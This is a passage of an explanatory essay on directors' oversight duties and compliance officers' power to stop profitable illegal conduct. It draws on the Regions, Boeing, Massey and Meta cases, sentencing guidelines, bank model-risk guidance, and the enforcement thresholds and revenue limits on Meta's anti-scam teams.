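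Strine replied that a Delaware company has no authority to break the law, however profitable that would be. In *The Duty of Good Faith in Corporate Law* (2006), Melvin Eisenberg accepted that a manager might break the law out of loyalty to shareholders, and he based the prohibition on a separate duty of good faith. In *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency* (1998), Cynthia Williams argued against treating legal penalties as the price of breaking the law. She argued that legislators ban conduct to prevent it, and that a company that ignores the ban and pays the penalty substitutes its own judgment for theirs.

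Easterbrook and Fischel's argument also fails by its own standard in the shop example. A fine works as a price only if the expected penalty equals the harm. The shop's buyers lose $6 million a year and the chance of a case is 10%, so the right penalty would be $60 million, three times what the lawyers expect. The discounts cost buyers more than they earn the shop, yet a manager who followed the professors' advice would keep them. To set the fine correctly, legislators would need to know how often such a shop gets caught. Companies can also make getting caught less likely, as Meta did in Japan by deleting the scam ads that regulators were searching for.

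One way to tell whether a penalty is a price or a prohibition is to look at what happens to a company that keeps paying it. A delivery firm can collect parking tickets for years, but a shop that kept publishing fake prices after its first fine would face larger fines, then a court order and eventually contempt of court. Laws against deceptive pricing and discriminatory lending escalate in this way, so a small first fine does not mean a company can pay to keep breaking them, and Strine made no exception for violations that cost little.

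The professors' argument is stronger when the law is unclear. If a merchant actually listed the lamp at $120 for a single day, the shop's lawyers may honestly consider the discount legal. The directors can then allow the offer and defend it in court, taking a legal risk without knowingly breaking the law. Similarly, the Meta staff document that compared fines with scam-ad revenue does not by itself prove a breach, because Meta's leaders may sincerely believe that a platform is not responsible for its advertisers' fraud.

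### A bank that waited and a manufacturer that tried

The real case closest to the shop's is that of Regions Bank. It approved card purchases when customers had enough money, then charged a $36 overdraft fee if other payments had left too little in the account by the time the purchase settled. Its deputy general counsel, Jeffrey Lee, said he had urged managers in early 2019 to stop charging the fees because they were illegal. That November, after losing his job, he sent the bank a draft lawsuit, and the board's audit committee received a copy. Lee alleged that executives meant to keep the fees until they had a replacement because the bank "did not want to take the revenue hit".

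The board hired a law firm to investigate, but the fees continued until July 2021. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later found that Regions could have stopped charging them sooner but had waited while it developed other revenue. The bank's compliance staff had advised that ending the fees first would carry less risk, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Denying Application to Certify Interlocutory Appeal*. Regions paid $191 million ($141 million for customers and a $50 million penalty) and did not admit the findings.

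If the $141 million was the gain and the $191 million the penalty, charging the fees was profitable on average as long as the chance of getting caught was below 141/191, or 74%. A shareholder, Katherine Brewer, sued to make the directors repay the $191 million. McCormick (2025), in *Brewer v. Turner*, refused to dismiss the claims against 13 of them. The directors argued that they had merely been slow. McCormick answered that "delay can be intentional" and that knowingly putting off the end of an illegal practice supports an inference of bad faith. Hiring a lawyer did not excuse them. She did dismiss the claims against directors who had left before Lee's complaint arrived, because they never saw it. The remaining directors may still win at trial, where they can dispute Lee's credibility and explain the delay.

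Boeing's directors fared better in their second case. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back the four bolts that held it. Shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to safety reports that the board had received. One recurring problem was stamping, which is how workers certify that they completed a manufacturing step correctly. The board's reports for 2023 showed no meaningful improvement in two years.

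Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. Managers had retrained staff, simplified instructions and looked for causes, so she concluded that the directors were monitoring a problem that managers were already trying to fix. To count as a red flag, a report must reach the directors, show them that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster, and concern misconduct similar to what later caused the damage. General business risks do not qualify. She also rejected a comparison with Massey, because Boeing's production targets were not illegal and managers had postponed them when problems arose.

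In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden read the ruling as a retreat from recent, broader decisions such as the one on Regions. They also note an important difference between the cases. The Regions board had allegedly chosen to keep breaking the law until it could replace the money, whereas nobody showed that Boeing's directors wanted its problems to continue, even though those problems lasted longer.

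### A memo at the shop

Suppose the shop's finance team writes this memo: "Misleading offers earn $5 million a year. We expect $2 million a year in penalties. Counsel considers the discounts illegal. We recommend keeping the model until next year's advertising revenue can make up for the lost revenue."

The first two sentences prove little, because companies routinely estimate legal costs, often for conduct they believe is lawful. Counsel's opinion makes the memo a warning, and the recommendation shows the motive that was so damaging in the Regions case. The memo's effect also depends on who has read it.

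| What exists | Who has seen it | How a Delaware judge would probably treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales results and complaint counts | Product team | No knowing breach by directors, unless the board had no system at all for hearing about consumer law |
| News of a rival's fine for fake discounts | Anyone who reads the news | Background that makes other warnings harder to miss |
| A quarterly report rating misleading offers a "moderate risk", with repairs under way | Board | A general risk, as in the second Boeing case |
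| The finance memo | Finance chief and general counsel | A warning to those officers, who must act on it or report it upward |
| The finance memo | Audit committee | A red flag for the committee, and for other directors if a judge can infer that they heard of it |

The safest response is to switch the model off. The shop can restore its old recommendation model in an afternoon, so it has less excuse for delay than Regions, which could say that it was redesigning how it processed payments. If the directors commission a legal review but leave the new model running until the advertising revenue arrives, they will have done roughly what the Regions board allegedly did.

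A partial repair is harder to judge. Lowering the enforcement threshold from 95% to 60% would block another 5,000 misleading offers, along with additional honest ones. If the profit is spread evenly over the offers, it would also cost the shop another $2.5 million a year. The ruling on Boeing suggests that judges will tolerate an imperfect effort, so directors who choose 95% to spare honest merchants have a good defense. The model would behave identically if they chose 95% to keep the $2.5 million after hearing that the offers are illegal, but they would then be much closer to the Regions case.

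Directors may also say that nobody understood why the model favored these offers. *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) notes that AI systems often work as black boxes, which complicates monitoring. That excuse is reasonable before anyone has found the problem but poor afterward, because the analyst can see that the model ranks a false discount highly without knowing why.

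### Why directors seldom pay

Shareholders who bring an oversight claim sue on the company's behalf, to recover what the company lost. If the shop earns $5 million a year from the discounts and never gets caught, it has lost nothing and nobody is likely to sue. The law forbids directors to rely on the company escaping punishment, but if it does escape, they are usually not held liable for breaching their oversight duty either.

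Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf after a scandal must first show why the board should not make that decision. They need specific facts suggesting that at least half of the current directors are too compromised to decide, usually because they could be liable themselves. Regions had 14 directors when Brewer sued, and she met the test with such facts about nine of them. If newcomers had replaced three of those nine before then, she would have failed.

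Plaintiffs have to find these facts before they can question witnesses or demand all the relevant emails. Brewer got about 20,000 pages by using a shareholder's right to inspect company records. In March 2025 Delaware limited that right mainly to formal records such as minutes and papers given to the board. *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, by Weinstein, Richter and Ranga, says the change may discourage oversight claims. A shareholder could probably still get the shop's memo if it went to the audit committee, but not if it stayed in the finance team's email.

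In the second Boeing case, Zurn also barred the plaintiffs from using documents that Boeing had handed over in a federal lawsuit, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*. Delaware has a commercial reason not to frighten directors, since, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), other states are trying to attract its companies by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to them.

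Insurance gives both sides a reason to settle. Directors' and officers' policies usually cover settlements but exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has established it. Shareholders must prove bad faith to win at trial, but doing so may release the insurer from paying. Strine saw this problem at Massey, where even the wealthy directors probably could not have covered the loss themselves. A settlement avoids a finding of bad faith, so the insurer pays instead of the directors.

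A company can also get the case dismissed through its own review. After a judge allowed an oversight suit against directors of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen to proceed, the board appointed a new director as the only member of a committee to review the suit. He concluded that it was not worth pursuing, and the court dismissed it in 2023, according to Weinstein and colleagues.

The Massey shareholders never got a trial either. Another coal company bought Massey in 2011, and people who give up their shares in a merger normally lose the right to sue on the old company's behalf. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claims for that reason in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*. Blankenship did go to prison for a year, but under criminal law, after a federal jury convicted him in 2015 of conspiring to violate mine safety standards.

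### The case against Meta's directors

Few shareholders who sue directors over a company's lawbreaking have got as far as Meta's, who won a $190 million settlement. The first of them sued in April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*. They accused Mark Zuckerberg and other directors of failing to stop repeated violations of users' privacy. They also alleged that the board had agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025) reported.

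The trial opened on July 16, 2025. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on Columbia Law School's blog that it was perhaps the first over an oversight claim against a director of a public company. The shareholders had once sought $8 billion. The parties announced a settlement on the second of eight scheduled days, before Zuckerberg had testified. The defendants agreed to a $190 million payment to Meta and to new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. By April 2026 the court had approved the deal, under which insurers pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

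The payment is 2.4% of the $8 billion and a little more than one day of Meta's 2025 profit. It goes to the company, so the users whose privacy was at issue get none of it. Zuckerberg could have paid the full $8 billion himself, which largely removed the usual worry that directors cannot afford a judgment. The shareholders more likely accepted so little because they doubted they could prove bad faith or the size of the loss. Since no judge ruled on the evidence, other boards learned little about how much a director can know about profitable violations before becoming liable for them.

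### Oversight claims over AI

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about a board's failure to manage AI risks, according to Bongiorno and colleagues. The nearest ruling came in 2024, in a suit by a shareholder of a telecommunications company. The shareholder alleged that the company had failed to stop its parent from centralizing customers' data to train AI. The judge dismissed the suit because the shareholder had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue, according to Law360's *Delaware vice chancellor shareholder does not show presuit demand was futile* (2024). Boards therefore have no precedent on how closely they must watch a model, and have to rely on cases about other subjects, such as overdraft fees, ice cream and aircraft.

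## The authority of compliance officers and its measured effects

Directors rarely see a model's output, so they rely on employees to tell them when it may be illegal. The chief compliance officer is responsible for doing this, but she can block a model only if the company gives her that power, which American law does not generally require. The federal government instead offers lighter punishment to companies that can show, after an offense, that they took compliance seriously.

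### What judges and prosecutors look for

Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have recommended a lower fine for a convicted company that had an effective compliance program. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) requires the program to be "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct", so a company can still qualify after failing to stop a particular offense. The company must set rules, train staff, look for violations, let employees report them without fear of retaliation, and discipline offenders. Whoever runs the program day to day must have adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access to the board or one of its committees. The commission does not define "appropriate authority" or require that it include the power to stop a product.

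The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for prosecutors to ask when they decide whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle, though it is not meant as a checklist. They ask how compliance staff compare with other departments in pay, rank and resources, whether the company has refused their requests for money, and whether executives sit in when compliance staff meet with directors. They ask whether managers accepted greater legal risk in pursuit of revenue. They also ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of compliance concerns, which is especially useful for judging how much power compliance staff really have.

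In September 2024 the department added questions about AI. Prosecutors now ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, who is accountable for the AI, and what standard of human decision-making the company compares it with. They also ask whether the company has much better technology for finding sales than for detecting risks. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that Daniel Kahn, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, said prosecutors would want to understand any such gap. The shop has a wide gap, with one analyst checking its sales model.

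Prosecutors were still using the 2024 questions in spring 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite reduced enforcement strong compliance programs remain essential*. In March 2026 the department released a single policy for all its divisions on companies that report their own offenses, according to Global Law Experts' *How the 2026 Sentencing Guideline Amendments and DOJ Corporate Enforcement Policy Change* (2026).

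### What a company gains

Suppose prosecutors treated the fake discounts as fraud and won a conviction against the shop. The judge would start with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure set by the seriousness of the crime, the shop's gain, and the loss it caused knowingly or recklessly. If the buyers' $6 million loss is the largest, that is the base fine. The judge would then calculate a culpability score, which starts at 5 points and sets the multiplier for the base fine. An effective compliance program takes off 3 points. If the shop has 1,000 employees and a senior executive condoned the fraud, the score rises by 4.

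| Who was involved | Recommended fine without an effective program | Recommended fine with one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in authority | $6 million to $12 million | $2.4 million to $4.8 million |
| A senior executive | $10.8 million to $21.6 million | $7.2 million to $14.4 million, on four conditions |

A company normally loses the 3-point reduction when a senior executive is involved, which is quite likely if the misbehavior is profitable. It can keep the reduction if the person running the program reports directly to the board or a committee, the program found the offense before outsiders did, the company promptly told the government, and nobody running the program took part in the offense. Reporting directly means the compliance officer has express authority to speak to directors in person about any suspected crime. A company that reports early, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility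 can get another 5 points taken off. In the executive's case, that would reduce the fine to between $1.2 million and $2.4 million.

Very few convicted companies earn these reductions. Federal courts sentenced 110 organizations in fiscal year 2025 and are known to have applied the fine rules to 36 of them. Only one of the 36 had an effective compliance program, and none had reported its own offense, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*. In 24 cases, someone in authority had taken part in the crime or tolerated it. These figures probably understate the value of a good program, because prosecutors may decline to charge a company that has one, which keeps it out of the figures. A good program can also spare a company an outside monitor.

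Even so, the expected reward is small. If nobody in authority is involved, the program saves the shop between $3.6 million and $7.2 million after a conviction. With a 1% chance of conviction in a given year, the expected saving is $36,000 to $72,000 a year, not enough to pay one experienced compliance officer. The reward also applies only to crimes, while disparate impact and most deceptive pricing lead to civil cases. A company that hires compliance staff only to reduce its fines will therefore hire few.

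### Where the compliance officer reports

The chief compliance officer reports to the general counsel at some companies and to the chief executive, the board or both at others. Prosecutors ask why a company chose its reporting line, but they do not prescribe one.

Putting compliance under the general counsel has practical advantages. The two jobs deal with the same laws, and product teams already listen to lawyers. Employees may also speak more freely, because their conversations with a company lawyer seeking facts for legal advice are usually confidential, even in court. But the general counsel's job of defending the company can conflict with the compliance officer's job of finding what it has done wrong. If the analyst's sample suggests that 10,000 offers are misleading, the compliance officer should want a full count, but a lawyer preparing for a lawsuit may not want one.

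In 2003, Senator Charles Grassley criticized Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company, because its general counsel was also its chief compliance officer. He wrote of "the stench of conflict in that arrangement." Health regulators have since pushed for separating the two roles. When Pfizer settled claims over illegal drug marketing in 2009, its agreement with the health department's inspector general barred the compliance chief from working under the general counsel or the finance chief.

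*Creating a Culture of Compliance* (2014), by the law professor Michele DeStefano, draws on interviews with general counsels and compliance officers and argues against a general rule that compliance be separate from the legal department. DeStefano doubted that a new department would by itself make a company more ethical. Separation can also weaken both offices, because the compliance officer loses the lawyers' influence over product teams and the lawyers can treat wrongdoing as somebody else's job.

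A compliance officer who reports to the chief executive can get a quick decision from someone who can overrule the product team. But the chief executive is also accountable for the sales forecast and can fire her. Reporting to the board protects her better, but directors meet too rarely to review launches. The compliance committee at the casino company Las Vegas Sands must meet at least four times a year, whereas Twitter's executives decided on experiments about once a week. Reporting to both makes sense because the chief executive can settle urgent disputes and the board can protect the officer when the chief executive is the problem. Rules that the Federal Reserve adopted in 2014 required chief risk officers at the largest banks, who oversee exposure to losses, to report to both.

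The worst arrangement is probably for control staff to report to the head of the business they are checking. Wells Fargo employees opened accounts and sold products that customers had not agreed to, because the bank had set them aggressive sales targets. The bank's independent directors investigated and reported in 2017 that risk managers in the branch business answered mainly to its head, who was responsible for those targets, and that the bank's central risk staff had too little power over the business.

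### What the studies found

Studies comparing compliance officers' rank with their companies' records have found discouraging results. In *To control or to compromise?*, Liu, Xu and Liu (2021) compared the compliance chief's seniority within the management team with violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Companies with higher-ranked compliance chiefs were more likely to have violated the law. They also paid higher audit fees, even when they had no violation.

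Liu and his co-authors concluded that promoting the compliance chief can be a compromise that allows more aggressive policies, rather than a control on them. Their audit-fee result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the company's risk accounts for the promotion, the fees and the violations. Auditors charge more for risky clients, and a company that does business where officials expect bribes has good reason to hire a senior compliance officer.

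*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, found a similar pattern among chief risk officers. It followed more than 100 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks expanded their use of new, risky derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. The paper suggests two reasons: many of the new officers saw their job as raising returns for shareholders, and managers elsewhere in the bank became less careful once someone else was responsible for risk. The second problem could easily arise with models. Some of the product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed already assumed that another team had checked their product.

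*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, scored about 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk controls. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives and was paid more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the directors on its risk committee had banking experience and met often. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and smaller losses on their shares' worst trading days. Across the whole period studied, a higher score in one year was associated with lower risk in the next.

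Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012) that, during the crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. The reporting line may not have caused the difference, because well-run banks may have been more likely to have the officer report to the board.

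Boards have been slow to take on compliance. Armour, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Board Compliance*, combined the public filings of 6,372 listed American companies from 2004 to 2017 with a register of federal prosecutions. Fewer than 5% of the companies had a board committee for compliance. Companies that prosecutors had recently pursued were much more likely to have one, although only five of 374 agreements with prosecutors had required it. Being in a heavily prosecuted industry made much less difference, so directors seem to respond mainly to enforcement against their own company.

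A company was also more likely to have a compliance committee if one of its directors sat on the board of another company that had one. This suggests that directors who have tried one find it useful, but Armour and colleagues do not claim that the committees reduce wrongdoing or that any of these relationships is causal.

Their study also gives reason to be cautious about surveys. In 2016 the accounting firm PwC reported that 20% of companies had a separate board committee for compliance or ethics. It had surveyed more than 800 executives worldwide, most of them compliance professionals who had chosen to respond. The researchers found such committees at only 6.8% of the large companies in the S&P 500 stock index in 2017. In another PwC survey, 85% of companies rated their compliance well above their peers'.

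In *Legitimating the Legitimate* (2014), Linda Treviño and colleagues interviewed ethics and compliance officers about their standing at work, which an organization chart does not show. Outside authorities want companies to have such officers, but colleagues often treat them as police or as an obstacle to business. The officers therefore spent much of their time building relationships and showing that they could be useful. Support from senior leaders helped a great deal. An officer in this position may hesitate to use a formal veto, since one unpopular decision could make colleagues less willing to cooperate with her later.

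### Why the results conflict

Companies often strengthen compliance because they are in trouble. A researcher who compares companies in a single year will find powerful compliance officers at the companies with the worst records, even if those officers are all doing good work.

Counting violations by the year of settlement can also make a compliance reform look like a failure when the misconduct came before it. Las Vegas Sands created its board compliance committee under a 2013 agreement with prosecutors about money laundering controls. In 2017 it settled a foreign-bribery case over payments made from 2006 to 2009, before the committee existed, and prosecutors gave the company credit for creating the committee.

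Good compliance work also uncovers offenses that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose a company commits ten offenses a year and one comes to light. A new compliance officer cuts the offenses to five but raises the detection rate from 10% to 30%, so 1.5 come to light on average. She has halved the harm, but the company's recorded violations have risen by half. Its total penalties will rise too, unless the authorities cut the penalty for each violation by at least a third. As Armour and his colleagues point out, managers may find it hard to justify spending on compliance when its effect on expected penalties is uncertain.

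Employee reports are similarly ambiguous. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal hotlines at hundreds of listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits later. If the shop's compliance officer persuades staff to report misleading offers, the number of reports will rise, and a board that treats the rise as bad news will be punishing her for doing her job.

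The bank studies partly avoid the detection problem because a fall in a bank's share price is public whether or not the risk officer was looking for trouble. A bribe gets into the data only if somebody finds it, so Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of harm is more reliable than a count of violations.

Rank is also a poor measure of power. Liu and his co-authors measured the compliance chief's position, and Pernell and her colleagues measured whether a bank had appointed a chief risk officer at all. A company can appoint an officer or give one a senior position without giving them any say over a sale. Ellul and Yerramilli's index is a better measure of power because it includes relative pay and an active board committee. But cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and avoid bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which accounts for differences between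 banks that never change, but not for a new chief executive who raises the risk officer's pay and sells the riskiest assets in the same year.

The results for banks may also overstate what compliance officers can achieve when misbehavior is profitable. A risk officer who prevents bad loans saves the bank money, at least in the long run, so the chief executive has a reason to listen. The shop's compliance officer wants to end something that earns $5 million a year, so she needs more authority than the risk officer to get the same result.

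A company could test the effect of authority directly. If it launches 200 changes to its models in a year, it could randomly choose 100 that the compliance officer has the right to block and let her only give advice on the rest. Outside testers, without knowing which group each change belonged to, would then check all 200 for misleading offers, including the versions she had blocked, and record which ones reached customers. Random selection would prevent the company from giving her authority over only its worst launches, and testing every change the same way would keep the count from depending on how many problems she found herself. The company would also learn how much revenue her decisions cost.

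If any launch could be vetoed, engineers might take more care with all of them, so the experiment could understate the veto's effect. The shop would also have to fix any illegal offers that testers found in the advice-only group, so the comparison could cover only the period before the fix. To compare whole companies, researchers could look for cases where regulators forced a new reporting line on some companies but not on similar ones, and date each offense by when it happened.

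### Bank staff who can restrict a model

Banks have had something close to this blocking power for years. They use models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses, and separate staff called validators check whether each model works. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the skill, independence and influence to get a model changed. Under the guidance, control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. Bank examiners checked whether banks followed it, so validators had an outside ally that the shop's analyst does not have.

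People with that authority can still yield to pressure. In January 2012 a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase was exceeding its risk limits and wanted to switch to a new model that would cut its measured risk by about half. The bank's model reviewers approved the switch, and the unit lost more than $6 billion that year. A task force of the bank's managers reported in 2013 that the new model relied on manual copying between spreadsheets and contained a calculation error. It also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the trading unit and may have been more willing to overlook flaws.

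On April 17, 2026, U.S. bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge and says reviewers need enough standing "to effect any change", but it does not mention a specific authority to restrict models. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, though a bank with an urgent business need can start earlier if it considers limits or closer monitoring. The guidance treats the rigor of a review as more important than the reviewers' place in the organization. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 changes the model risk playbook* reported advice that outside validators can be acceptable if they have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners.

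Banks now risk less by ignoring regulators' guidance on managing models. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), though they can still act if poor control of a model leads to illegal or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, including chatbots, and AI agents because they are changing so fast. The regulators said they would soon ask for comments on how banks use AI. Until they issue rules for it, each bank must decide for itself whether anyone has the authority to block a chatbot.

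Validators also look mainly for failures that could hurt the bank financially, in line with the new guidance, which defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A lending model that predicts repayment accurately may pass validation even if it rejects more Black applicants than necessary, because the bank is not losing money on it. A bank therefore needs a separate check for discrimination, and the staff who do it need the same power as validators to restrict the model.

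### Authority that can be checked

A compliance officer's job title is a poor guide to whether she can stop a profitable model, but some of her powers leave evidence that a director, prosecutor or monitor can ask to see.

| Power | Evidence that she has it | Arrangement that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a launch | A written rule that the launch needs her approval, and examples of launches she stopped or changed | Product teams must consult her but can go ahead anyway |
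| Budget | Enough staff and direct access to the model's data, with a record of any requests refused | She has to ask the product team for data, or finance can cut her budget when sales fall |
| Protection from dismissal | Only the board can fire her or cut her pay | The chief executive can replace her and tell the board afterward |
| Pay not tied to sales | Directors set her bonus using measures other than revenue and growth | She gets the same sales bonus as the product managers |
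| Access to the board | Regular meetings with directors without other executives in the room | The general counsel edits or delivers her reports |

The Sentencing Guidelines do not list protection from dismissal among their requirements, but European law gives it to data protection officers, who have a similar job. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organizations to appoint such an officer, who reports to the highest level of management and may not be dismissed or penalized for doing the job. A compliance officer's pay is harder to separate from revenue at a company that pays its executives in shares. Even without a sales bonus, an officer with $2 million in stock loses money if the share price falls because she stopped a launch.

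The record of stopped launches is the most informative item in the table, but it can be ambiguous. If the shop's compliance officer has not stopped a launch in three years, product teams may be dropping illegal ideas before they reach her, or she may have learned not to object. A director could ask her in private which launch she last opposed, how much it was expected to earn and whether it went ahead.

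## Limits on the staff who can correct a model

Once a model is running, engineers and analysts on safety teams can correct it from day to day by blocking accounts, ads or offers without asking a director first. Companies set numerical limits on these staff, such as how certain they must be before they act or how much revenue their decisions may cost the company.

### How Meta handled a suspected scammer

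According to the Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted, Meta's systems estimated the probability that an advertiser was committing fraud before each ad auction. Meta banned the advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95%. If the estimate was lower but the advertiser still seemed likely to be a scammer, Meta let it keep advertising but charged it more. Meta introduced this surcharge in 2024 and called it a "penalty bid".

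Suppose the surcharge is 50% and the winner of an auction pays just enough to beat the next bidder. An honest shop bids $8 for a thousand views, and a suspected scammer bids $10. Without the surcharge, the suspected scammer wins and pays $8. With it, beating the shop would cost $12, which is more than the suspected scammer bid, so the shop gets the slot. A suspected scammer who bids $15 still wins, but pays $12 instead of $8.

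Because of the surcharge on suspicious advertisers, Meta shows fewer scam ads and earns more from each one that remains. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the aim was to make those advertisers less competitive, and that tests had found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, Meta did not profit from the policy. But the surcharge drives out the scammers who can afford the least, and those who can pay the most per view probably take the most from the people who see their ads.

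Meta also counted strikes against advertisers. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some big spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. Allowing large advertisers more strikes is defensible, because a company that runs 100,000 ads would collect 500 by mistake if the system wrongly flagged one ad in 200. A limit on the share of bad ads would allow for such errors without protecting fraudsters. In 2024 Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged the company higher prices instead of banning it, and says it later cut ties.

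When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams in 2024, its staff found that only 23% violated company policy. The others, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Around the start of 2023, after layoffs, Meta also told its safety staff to limit their use of its computers, which it wanted for virtual reality and AI, and merely to "keep the lights on". Stone said Meta has substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads in recent years.

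### What a 95% threshold implies

An enforcement threshold reflects a judgment about two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, c the cost of blocking an honest advertiser and h the cost of missing a fraudulent one. Blocking the advertiser costs (1 − p) × c on average, because it does damage only if the advertiser is honest. Leaving it alone costs p × h. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

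p > c / (c + h)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the company should block any advertiser who is more likely than not to be a fraudster. A 95% threshold implies that c is 19 times h, so banning one honest business is as bad as missing 19 fraudulent ones. This is an interpretation of the number, not Meta's stated reason for choosing it. It also assumes that the estimates are accurate, meaning that 95 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 95% are fraudsters.

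A small business that finds its customers through Facebook may lose most of its sales overnight if it is wrongly banned. Even so, 19 to 1 is a high ratio when one fraudulent advertiser can take several people's savings.

The threshold also rises if the company counts the revenue it would lose by blocking a fraudster. Call that loss r. Blocking now costs r whenever the advertiser is guilty, as well as c whenever it is innocent, so the company blocks only when

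p > c / (c + h − r)

The threshold for the shop in the earlier examples would vary widely depending on what it counted. Its 10,000 misleading offers earn $5 million a year in gross profit, or $500 each, and cost buyers $600 each. The expected legal penalty is $2 million, or $200 per offer. Suppose blocking an honest offer also costs $500.

| Harm the shop counts | Threshold if it ignores the lost profit | Threshold if it counts the lost profit |
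|---|---|---|
| The buyers' loss, $600 | 45% | 83% |
| Only its own expected penalty, $200 | 71% | None; it never blocks |

In the last case, each misleading offer earns the shop more than its expected cost, so the shop would keep even an offer it knew to be fraudulent.

A company can therefore choose a 95% threshold without believing that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraud. Even if it thought the two mistakes were equally bad, it would still choose 95% if the lost scam revenue equaled about 95% of the harm. Outsiders cannot tell from the threshold alone which calculation a company made, or whether it made one.

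Both formulas leave out actions between a ban and doing nothing, such as an identity check, which is far less harmful to an honest advertiser than a ban. Meta asked a company that verifies advertisers for Google what it charged, and staff described the price of at least $20 per advertiser as too expensive. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process took too long. Meta could have checked only the advertisers it already suspected for a fraction of the roughly $2 billion it would have cost to check them all.

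### The revenue guardrail

Meta also limited how much revenue its enforcement staff could give up. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's total revenue, according to a February document that Reuters reviewed. Meta's revenue in those six months was about $90 billion:

0.0015 × $90 billion = $135 million

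Staff had estimated that scam ads with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. If the team had used its whole revenue allowance on those ads and made no mistakes, it could have removed about 4% of them, measured by revenue. The actual share would have been smaller because honest ads that the team blocked by mistake also counted toward the allowance. "Let's be cautious," the manager in charge wrote. "We have specific revenue guardrails."

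Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and one fact in the same documents supports him. During 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had been bringing in $67 million a month. Removing those four would have used up $135 million in about two months, so either Meta was willing to exceed the figure or it expected other advertisers to fill most of the empty slots. But the manager plainly told the team to treat the figure as a limit, and a projection acts as a limit when staff expect trouble for missing it.

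The 0.15% guardrail was also small compared with Meta's goal for 2025, which was to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods by 2.8 percentage points, more than 18 times as much. Meta must have expected honest advertisers to replace nearly all the lost revenue, or most of the reduction to come from something other than this team's work.

The guardrail has since become part of the legal case against Meta. Santa Clara County alleges that the company placed internal limits on its anti-scam work to protect revenue (Quartz, 2026). If a court accepts that claim, the guardrail will have increased Meta's legal exposure, though finance staff meant it to make earnings predictable.

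Outsiders can't easily tell how much fraud Meta could have removed without the limit. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reported that Meta had removed 134 million pieces of scam ad content by November 2025, while Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, and took this as some evidence that Meta was doing worse. But a company can also remove more scams because more scammers try to use it, and the article acknowledged that no platform publishes how common scams are among its ads.

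### The team that halved banned ads from China

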